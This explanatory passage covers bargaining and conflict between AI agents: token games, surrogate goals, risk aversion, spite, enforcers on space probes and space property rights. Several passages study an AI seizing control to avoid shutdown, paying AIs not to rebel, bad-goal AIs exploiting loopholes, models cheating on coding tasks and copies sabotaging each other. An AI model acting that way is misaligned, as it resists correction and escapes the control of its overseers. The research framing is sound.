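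Each scenario also offered only two choices, giving in or refusing. A real target might respond by running its own advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A threat against one agent may also draw in a third, while burning money affects nobody else.

### How often safe improvements exist

Even willing agents can use a safe Pareto improvement only if one exists in their situation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study this with token games, which they introduced in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). In a token game, the players first commit to the real actions they will take after each combination of otherwise meaningless symbols. Each player then secretly chooses a symbol, and both reveal their choices at once.

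The example is a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede in the ordinary game. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, which a binding agreement can make use of.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
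|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only player 1 chooses the symbol for daring, player 2 actually concedes and receives 3 of the 8 units from player 1. If both choose that symbol, they hold a random draw with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash; otherwise, both swerve.

Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so both players face the same choices on a different scale, and neither has a new reason to dare. The argument relies on two assumptions, which *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) states formally. The first is that removing an option that is always worse than another doesn't change how players behave. The second is that players play two games the same way if the games differ only in their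 labels and scale.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld then allow the players to do more and prove exact conditions for each case. They count an outcome as possible if it remains after both players rule out options that are always worse.

- **Burning resources.** In a two-player game, an improvement exists if no possible outcome is efficient. It can also exist if there is exactly one efficient pair of payoffs, as long as this is the best possible result for one player and that player could also do worse. Where plain token games offer nothing, burning resources can help only one of the two players.
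- **Paying each other.** An improvement exists if every possible outcome falls short of the highest total payoff. Otherwise, some player must get the same payoff in every possible outcome that reaches the highest total. This must be that player's best or worst payoff, and the player must have at least one other.
- **Selling a bet to an outsider.** The players always choose the actions with the highest total, keep only the payoffs that their symbols would originally have given them, and owe the surplus to an outside bettor. They share the price the bettor pays for this right. An improvement exists unless all possible outcomes have the same total and no excluded outcome has a higher one.

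They also show that a computer can efficiently find the best improvement in the first two cases. To see how often improvements exist, they generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. The table includes an older method, in which players send delegates and change what the delegates want.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Delegates with changed goals | 6.4% |
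| Plain token games | 9.0% |
| Token games with burning | 10.6% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks because in 33 per cent of all games, payments made possible an improvement that only one player could gain from. Both players could gain in about 13 per cent. In most of those games they preferred different improvements, so they would have to bargain over which to use.

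Dividing a fixed stock is also a harder case than a typical random game. In the example with demands for 70, the peaceful outcomes are 70–30, 30–70 and 50–50. Each uses all 100 units, so neither agent can gain unless the other loses, and all three outcomes must stay as they are. Because a token game must rescale all of an agent's payoffs in the same way, the payoff from war must also stay the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's conditions imply that neither burning nor payments can help. The limited war improves one outcome and leaves the others unchanged, so it changes the agents' incentives and needs the extra promise about demands.

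In theory, selling a bet would work in this example. A and B would agree never to fight. After a clash of symbols, they would keep 20 units each and give the bettor the other 60. A bettor who expected a clash four times in nine would pay about 27 units for this right, which would raise each agent's average from 37 to 50. But the bettor must have no influence over the talks, because a powerful third agent that stood to gain 60 units from a clash would have a reason to provoke one. And if A and B own everything between them, there is nobody to sell the bet to.

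If one agent values nearby stars and the other distant ones, some divisions produce a higher total value than others. Agents that want different things therefore have more room for improvements with payments than agents that want the same things.

### What could stop agents from using them

Earlier commitments could rule out a safe improvement before anyone considers it. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the people who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. The exception would need careful wording, since an AI with bad goals might try to use it as a loophole.

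DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the agent may make reckless demands because it expects to lose only something harmless. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it has something to lose when it sets its demands.

A rival will also want to know whether the prospect of a safer conflict has raised an agent's demands, and researchers have not settled on a test. Suppose A demands 60 units whether or not B joins the agreement, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known from the start that B would stay out. A meets one possible condition, that it not demand more because B joined, but fails another, that it not demand more because it expected an agreement. DiGiovanni thinks the first condition may be enough, but reports that some researchers consider the second important too.

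The forum post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues that an agent can sometimes give in without making threats profitable. Suppose the fair split is 50 each, war is worth 20 to each agent, and A demands 70. If B accepts with a probability just under 60 per cent and otherwise goes to war, A gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it gains nothing by making the demand. The post adds that B need not give in to a rival that made itself unable to back down because it expected others to yield.

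This policy deters only rivals that understand it before they commit. If A has already locked in a demand for 70, war still follows about 40 per cent of the time. B could combine the policy with a safe improvement, which would make those wars less destructive. A rival may accept a surrogate goal more easily than a policy of refusal, because a surrogate goal doesn't change the rival's chance of winning a concession.

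Real examples are scarce. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and "counting coup", in which warriors on the Great Plains of North America won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. Both reduced bloodshed, but they depended on shared customs that two AIs built by rival developers might lack.

AIs capable of a catastrophic war might work out such agreements themselves. DiGiovanni expects them to do so by default, but is not confident enough to leave it to them. In the experience of researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even when given a lot of background material.

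The Center plans to look for models that recommend commitments incompatible with a later safe improvement, fail to suggest such an improvement where it would clearly help, or make a high-stakes decision without looking into the options. Other tests will check whether models understand the definition, reason correctly about a rival's incentives, and can identify which questions are still open. The tests will start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and finally to simulated conflicts. The researchers will also try simple remedies, such as giving a model reading material on the subject.

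DiGiovanni thinks clear mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and does not know how well results from current models will apply to later ones. If the tests are uninformative, the Center will put more effort into theory and into preparing AI systems to help with the research. The theoretical questions include whether the renegotiation result still holds when one agent commits first, and whether a surrogate goal could reassure a rival that cannot verify what an agent would otherwise have done.

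## Goals and enforcement that make peace more likely

A surrogate goal changes what a rival threatens. Other features of an agent's goals determine how many deals it would accept. The more deals two agents would both accept, the more they can misjudge each other and still avoid a war.

### Diminishing value and spite

Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all 100 units in a war with B, and fighting uses up or destroys no resources. If both value resources linearly, war is worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, so both will accept only a 60-40 split. If A overestimates its chances by even one percentage point, no split is acceptable to both.

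If each agent's utility is the square root of its share, war gives A an expected utility of 0.6 × √100 = 6, the same as a guaranteed 36 units. It gives B an expected utility of 4, the same as a guaranteed 16 units. Both therefore accept any split that gives A between 36 and 84 units. Even if each believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would need only 49 units, so they could still agree.

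Spite, meaning a wish for a rival to have less, narrows the range of splits both sides will accept. Suppose value is linear and each side loses 10 units in a war, so that both accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70. War leaves A with 50 units on average and B with 30. If each agent subtracts half of the other's holdings from its own score, A scores 50 − 15 = 35 from war. A deal that gives A x units scores x − 0.5(100 − x), so A now needs at least about 56.7 units to accept. The same calculation for B limits A's share to about 63.3.

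If each agent subtracts all of the other's holdings from its own score, the only split both accept is 60 to 40. Losing 10 units in a war no longer deters either agent, because its rival loses 10 as well. With any more spite, no split is acceptable to both. Goodwill widens the range of acceptable splits. If each agent adds half of the other's holdings to its score, both accept any split that gives A between 30 and 90 units.

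An agent can gain from spite if the other side has none. If A counts each unit B holds as a loss equal to one of its own, and B does not care what A holds, A needs at least 60 units and B still accepts a deal that gives A up to 70. Nash's rule then gives A 65 units, compared with 60 if A were not spiteful. A therefore has a reason to become spiteful, or to pretend to be.

### Patience, place and limited wants

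*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that could seize control from people who might shut it down. Short-sighted agents leave the people in control even when the risk of shutdown is considerable, because they care too little about the future to give up reward now.

Two AIs could face a similar choice. Suppose A earns 1 unit per period, but B has a 5 per cent chance of destroying it in each period. A could end the danger by fighting a war it would certainly win, but it would lose 5 units in doing so. If A values a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now, peace is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, and war is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) − 5, or 5. If it values that unit at 0.99, peace is worth about 17 and war is worth 95. Greater patience therefore makes war more attractive, as in Skaperdas's two-period example.

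An impatient agent would also have little interest in distant galaxies. If it discounted the future by 1 per cent a year, a galaxy that took two million years to reach would be worth practically nothing to it. But it might still fight over the solar system, and it might not look far enough ahead to avoid a dangerous arms race.

Attachment to particular places makes peace more likely if the agents value different places. If both want the same place, resources that could have been divided can become indivisible. Suppose A and B each value region X at 80 and region Y at 20, perhaps because X contains the Sun. Suppose again that A would win everything with probability 0.6 and that fighting would waste nothing. War is then worth 60 to A and 40 to B. An agent left with only Y would have 20, so it would rather fight. To avoid war, they would have to share X, which may be impossible if each wants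 to rebuild all of it.

Attachment can also make possession more secure. As in the hawk-dove game, an owner that values a site far more than a newcomer does will fight for it at much worse odds than the newcomer would accept. Newcomers that know this have good reason to look elsewhere.

Agents with goals that they can fully satisfy may be the easiest to persuade not to fight. Suppose B needs 10 units to get everything it wants, and anything less is worthless to it. War would satisfy B with probability 0.4, while a deal giving it 10 units would satisfy it for certain, so A can keep up to 90. Limited wants don't help if they add up to more than the stock, as with Dai's paperclip and staple makers, which each needed 60 per cent of the universe. B must also be sure of keeping its 10 units. If it expects an attack, it may want the other 90 for its defences and bargain as hard as an agent with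 unlimited wants.

### Training and measuring these traits

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to value additional resources less the more they have. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its goals conflicted with ours, people could pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of taking over. It would still be useful if its goals turned out well. Forethought sketches some possible training methods and is cautiously optimistic.

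This protection weakens as the AI gets stronger. An agent with square-root utility that would win everything with probability p needs a guaranteed share of p². If p is 0.1, it will settle for 1 unit out of 100, while an agent with linear utility would need 10. If p is 0.99, it needs 98 units, so its caution makes little difference. Forethought accepts that the argument does not cover AIs that are nearly certain to win, but expects it to cover earlier, weaker ones. A reader objected that risk-averse AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would get no warning. But an AI that revealed its bad goals in return for payment would provide a similar warning without the damage of a failed rebellion.

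*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how models treat risk by offering them a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. An agent with square-root utility would take any sure amount above 5. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfectly risk-neutral. They found that newer models more often simply calculate the expected value, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's choices depended surprisingly little on what the payoffs were.

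This trend makes peace less likely, since risk-neutral agents with no war costs have only one acceptable split. But not every model follows it. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Opus 5 was also less consistent. Its point of indifference moved by about 1.5 tokens when it was shown all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time, while the three other leading models in that test did not change.

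Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts when it has real power. They also tested only even odds, whereas a bid for control might offer a small chance of an enormous gain. Because a model has no use for tokens, its choices may show how it calculates but little about its preferences.

Measurements of spite and attachment to place are harder to find, but a similar test could detect spite. A researcher could offer an agent either 10 units for itself and 10 for a rival, or 8 for itself and none for the rival. An agent that subtracts half of its rival's holdings from its own would value the first option at 5 and the second at 8, so it would give up 2 units to leave its rival with nothing.

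### How a modest agent loses out

An agent that values each additional unit less than the last avoids war partly by accepting worse deals. The table shows the divisions under Nash's rule for the war without costs that A would win with probability 0.6, with A's units listed before B's.

| | B has linear value | B has square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| A has linear value | 60, 40 | 73, 27 |
| A has square-root value | 48, 52 | 61, 39 |

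If two developers care only about how many units their own agent gets, each does better by building an agent with linear value, whatever the other developer does. The result is the pair of agents for which a misjudgement is most dangerous. Two modest agents would have divided the stock in almost the same way, with much less danger of war.

A modest agent could protect itself by committing to refuse anything below 40 units, even though it would privately settle for 16. If the rival believes this, the modest agent does as well as an agent with linear value. But if the rival has linear value, the commitment again leaves only one split that both would accept, so the modest agent loses the safety its modesty provided.

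Current models may be softer bargainers than people. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), people and AI agents negotiated during a game of conquest. People reached a deal in 83.5 per cent of their negotiations, compared with 94 per cent for the standard AI agents and 96 per cent for agents that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. People also won significantly more often than the standard agents. But agreeing readily is not always a losing strategy. The Gemini agents accepted deals outright in 79.8 per cent of negotiations, compared with 56.3 per cent for people, and still did about as well as people.

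An AI that accepted every offer would never start a war by refusing one. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, doubts that developers would build an AI so easy to exploit, and notes that bargaining could fail under any firmer policy. An enforcer could make it safer for an agent to make modest demands by protecting what it already has, but the enforcer would have to work over very long distances.

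### Why punishment comes too late

Police on Earth can usually wait for a crime and then punish it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that this would fail in space. If one party conquers another's galaxy, the neighbours may need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Each would also prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

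Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. A radio signal would take more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

Long delays also make it hard to punish a broken contract. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to fill some of his computers with blissful minds, and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From a distance, Earl cannot easily tell what Andy's computers are running. If Andy cheats and the news takes two million years to reach Earl, Earl will have kept his side of the deal all that time and received nothing in return.

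If space is defence-dominant, owners can mostly protect themselves from conquest, but the same advantage protects an owner that harms everyone else. Forethought worries about three such harms: a wasteful race for unclaimed stars, weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, and suffering on an enormous scale. It reports one estimate that there is about a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever deliberately trigger a collapse of empty space. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that without effective governance, small risks would add up across many independent settlements until disaster was almost inevitable. For example, if each of a million settlements had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing such a collapse, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63 per cent.

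AI agents with different goals might not worry about all of these harms. A paperclip maker may not care about suffering, but it would lose everything if empty space collapsed. A ban on weapons that could cause such a collapse should therefore be one of the easier rules for them to agree on.

### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's solution is to send a superintelligent enforcer with every probe, an idea it takes from a brief passage in AI 2040's space governance supplement. Forethought calls this AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

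The enforcer would arrive with the probe and stay powerful enough to defeat anyone in the new colony. To do this, it might have to monitor heavy industry and check that every new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. It would stop any departing probe that did not carry a copy of the enforcer or that broke agreed limits on racing. It would also inspect how colonists used computing power and other resources.

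Owners in different star systems could ask their local enforcers to police a contract, so one owner could trust another to keep it. Agent A could also make a binding promise to give agent B a thousand galaxies after a peaceful launch, because an enforcer would already be in each galaxy when the transfer was due. Forethought is less sure whether the enforcers should also collect taxes for shared projects.

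Otherwise, colonists would govern themselves. The enforcers would accept changes to their rules from a legitimate authority, such as a vote by everyone, although the expansion of the universe would eventually put distant colonies out of reach of any message. The enforcers could also switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. This would end the surveillance, but also the protection against suffering.

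The first enforcer must be ready before the launch of the first probe that could win a race for space, because an enforcer that left later might never catch up. This could mean delaying expansion while people or AIs settle the rules. Hurried rules could lock in a mistake for billions of years. Broad rules might prevent moral and social progress, narrow ones might leave loopholes, and if the rules are easy to change, the wrong people may change them.

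Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all colonies to be well below one. With a billion galaxies and a million settled systems in each, each system's chance of failure would have to be far below one in 10¹⁵. Copying one well-tested design everywhere would make separate failures less likely, but a hidden flaw would affect every colony at once.

Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them fail. If the colonies are divided equally among 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 63 per cent, but each flaw affects only 1 per cent of colonies. Variety is better if the damage stays local, but a single design is better if one rogue colony could destroy the rest.

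The surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site. Governments could use similar tools to find political opponents, and Forethought would not trust any present government with them. Forethought hopes that developers will eventually be able to prove that an AI enforces only a narrow set of rules, and would probably oppose the plan without that proof. Rival AI agents would need the same proof, because they would be giving the enforcer lasting power over everything they owned.

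The enforcer would also change later bargaining. A forum post, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a similar system to keep peace between countries on Earth and block early claims to space. A commenter asked what happens if countries cannot agree once war is no longer possible. Each country could keep what it already has on Earth, but nobody owns the stars yet, so there is no existing division to fall back on.

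Suppose A would get 60 of 100 units in a bargain under the threat of war. If the enforcer bans both war and unauthorised settlement, neither agent gets anything until they agree, and Nash's rule gives each 50. If it bans war but allows an open race that A is certain to win, A can take all 100. A might reject the first set of rules, and B might reject the second, so choosing the rules already divides much of the stock. The post also suggests that America and China could each build a system to watch the other side, but it leaves open what happens when the two systems disagree.

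### Property rights before the first launch

One way to settle the default is to assign ownership of space before anyone leaves to claim it. The AI Futures Project does this in AI 2040, which it presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, which Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China jointly control AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. By then, countries or companies have probably given their AIs different values, and the AIs bargain among themselves to resolve conflicts. The project moved its plans for space to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that galaxy auctions would put off policymakers.

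The supplement would distribute claims to space widely and let people sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. Clear claims would remove much of the reason to race. An early division may also be easier to negotiate, because the parties do not yet know who will be stronger. If A and B each have an even chance of becoming the stronger side, both may accept 50 of 100 units. Once A learns that it has a 90% chance of winning a war, it has little reason to accept less than 90 units, unless war would be costly or each additional unit is worth less to A than the one before.

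Critics doubt that such claims would survive the arrival of superintelligence. Property lasts only while someone powerful defends it, and the Aztecs' ownership of their gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it. Several AIs might respect each other's property to avoid war, but that arrangement would not include people.

One reply is that developers may succeed in training AIs to follow the law and a published description of how they should behave, so existing rights could carry over. This would require training that works much better than today's, since current models still cheat on programming tasks. Another reply, based on the hawk-dove game, is that an AI that ignored human claims would weaken the convention that protects its own property from other AIs. But California's miners kept their agreements with each other while taking land from Indians, so a convention among the strong can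 last without protecting the weak. Human claims would be much safer if the enforcers on the probes upheld them.

Another objection is that lasting claims could make inequality permanent. If people can sell their shares, those who were rich when superintelligence arrived could buy most of space and keep it forever. Critics compare this with Russia in the 1990s, where many citizens sold their privatization vouchers cheaply and a few people gained control of state companies. The inequality could matter even if everyone was rich by today's standards, because more energy can support a longer life. An owner of 1,000 galaxies might be able to live about 1,000 times as long as an owner of one. People who expect this inequality may also take reckless risks to get rich before superintelligence arrives.

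Defenders reply that even the poorest would be far better off than people are now, and that redistributing existing wealth is politically unrealistic. Some also doubt that there is enough money on Earth to buy more than a small fraction of the shares. Critics answer that a ban on selling would prevent concentration without redistributing anything, though it would also block trades that benefit both sides. Equal holdings could have another advantage if agents can form coalitions, because they are harder to overturn than unequal ones.

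The supplement also considers releasing space in stages, such as 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. This would leave time to correct mistakes. But people or AIs could copy themselves to claim more in later rounds, so the rules would have to count an owner and all its copies as one. The plan would also need an enforcer to stop anyone from settling the unreleased regions early.

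Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* favours delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. The post on the night watchman compares early claims to an imaginary treaty in which England gave the other major powers Canada in exchange for everything in the Milky Way except Earth. Nobody in 1700, when the treaty is set, could have known what they were giving away or spoken for later generations. Waiting would give everyone a better idea of what they were dividing, but it could also reveal who was strong enough to refuse an equal share.

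### What developers might have to agree on

The companies and governments that build the first powerful agents will choose many of these features, deliberately or not. Their choices may not last, because an agent that can rewrite its goals might make itself care more about large amounts of resources so that it can bargain harder. Torges argues that developers should still coordinate before their AIs bargain, rather than leave the problem to the AIs.

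Good values and high intelligence may not be enough to prevent conflict. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to fighting one. Two highly intelligent AIs with different ideas of a fair split could bargain over which idea to use, but they would then need a fair way to settle that dispute, which they could also disagree about, and so on. Torges thinks they might reason their way to a shared rule, but doubts that training would reliably produce agents that do.

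Separate training makes a mismatch more likely, because an AI learns to deal with the kinds of partner it meets in training. Torges points to experiments in which one person proposes how to split some money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 42 to 48 per cent among Western students and from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies.

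Developers can agree on a rule more easily than their AIs can, because they know less about who would gain from each one. Suppose each of two rules would give one developer 3 and the other 1, and both get nothing if they choose different rules. They may argue if they know which rule favours whom, but if they have no idea, each expects 2 from either rule, and a conversation is enough to settle on one. People also tend to care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning a larger share of something vast, which should make agreement easier.

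Developers could build separate AIs with compatible features. For example, they could give human trainers the same instructions for judging how an AI bargains, or adopt a common procedure for high-stakes negotiations. Torges expects such agreements to need little enforcement, because a developer that abandons the shared rule harms its own AI too. But an agreement to build modest agents would need more enforcement. In the earlier table, each developer gains units by secretly building an agent with linear value, so the developers would have to inspect each other's training.

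Developers could also build one AI together, so AIs would not have to bargain with each other. Torges prefers this, particularly in a close race, but the developers would have to agree on how the AI should weigh their goals and then run a joint organisation. Torges knows of no case in which rivals built a single system just to solve a coordination problem. Countries worked together on the CERN physics laboratory and the International Space Station largely to pool money and expertise. Antitrust law may also restrict what companies can agree on.

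Agents might sometimes coordinate without an agreement. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent facing a very similar one may cooperate because it expects the other to make the same choice. But the three copies of Claude in Anthropic's translation experiment sabotaged each other, and random differences in training can give even similar systems incompatible rules.

If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its rule. In a close race, each may fix its AI's rule before seeing what the others have chosen. Torges suggests training or testing rival AIs against each other before release, so that developers discover a mismatch while they can still correct it. If every new AI had to work well with those already in use, later developers would adopt the first one's rule. But every developer would then have a stronger reason to release its AI first.
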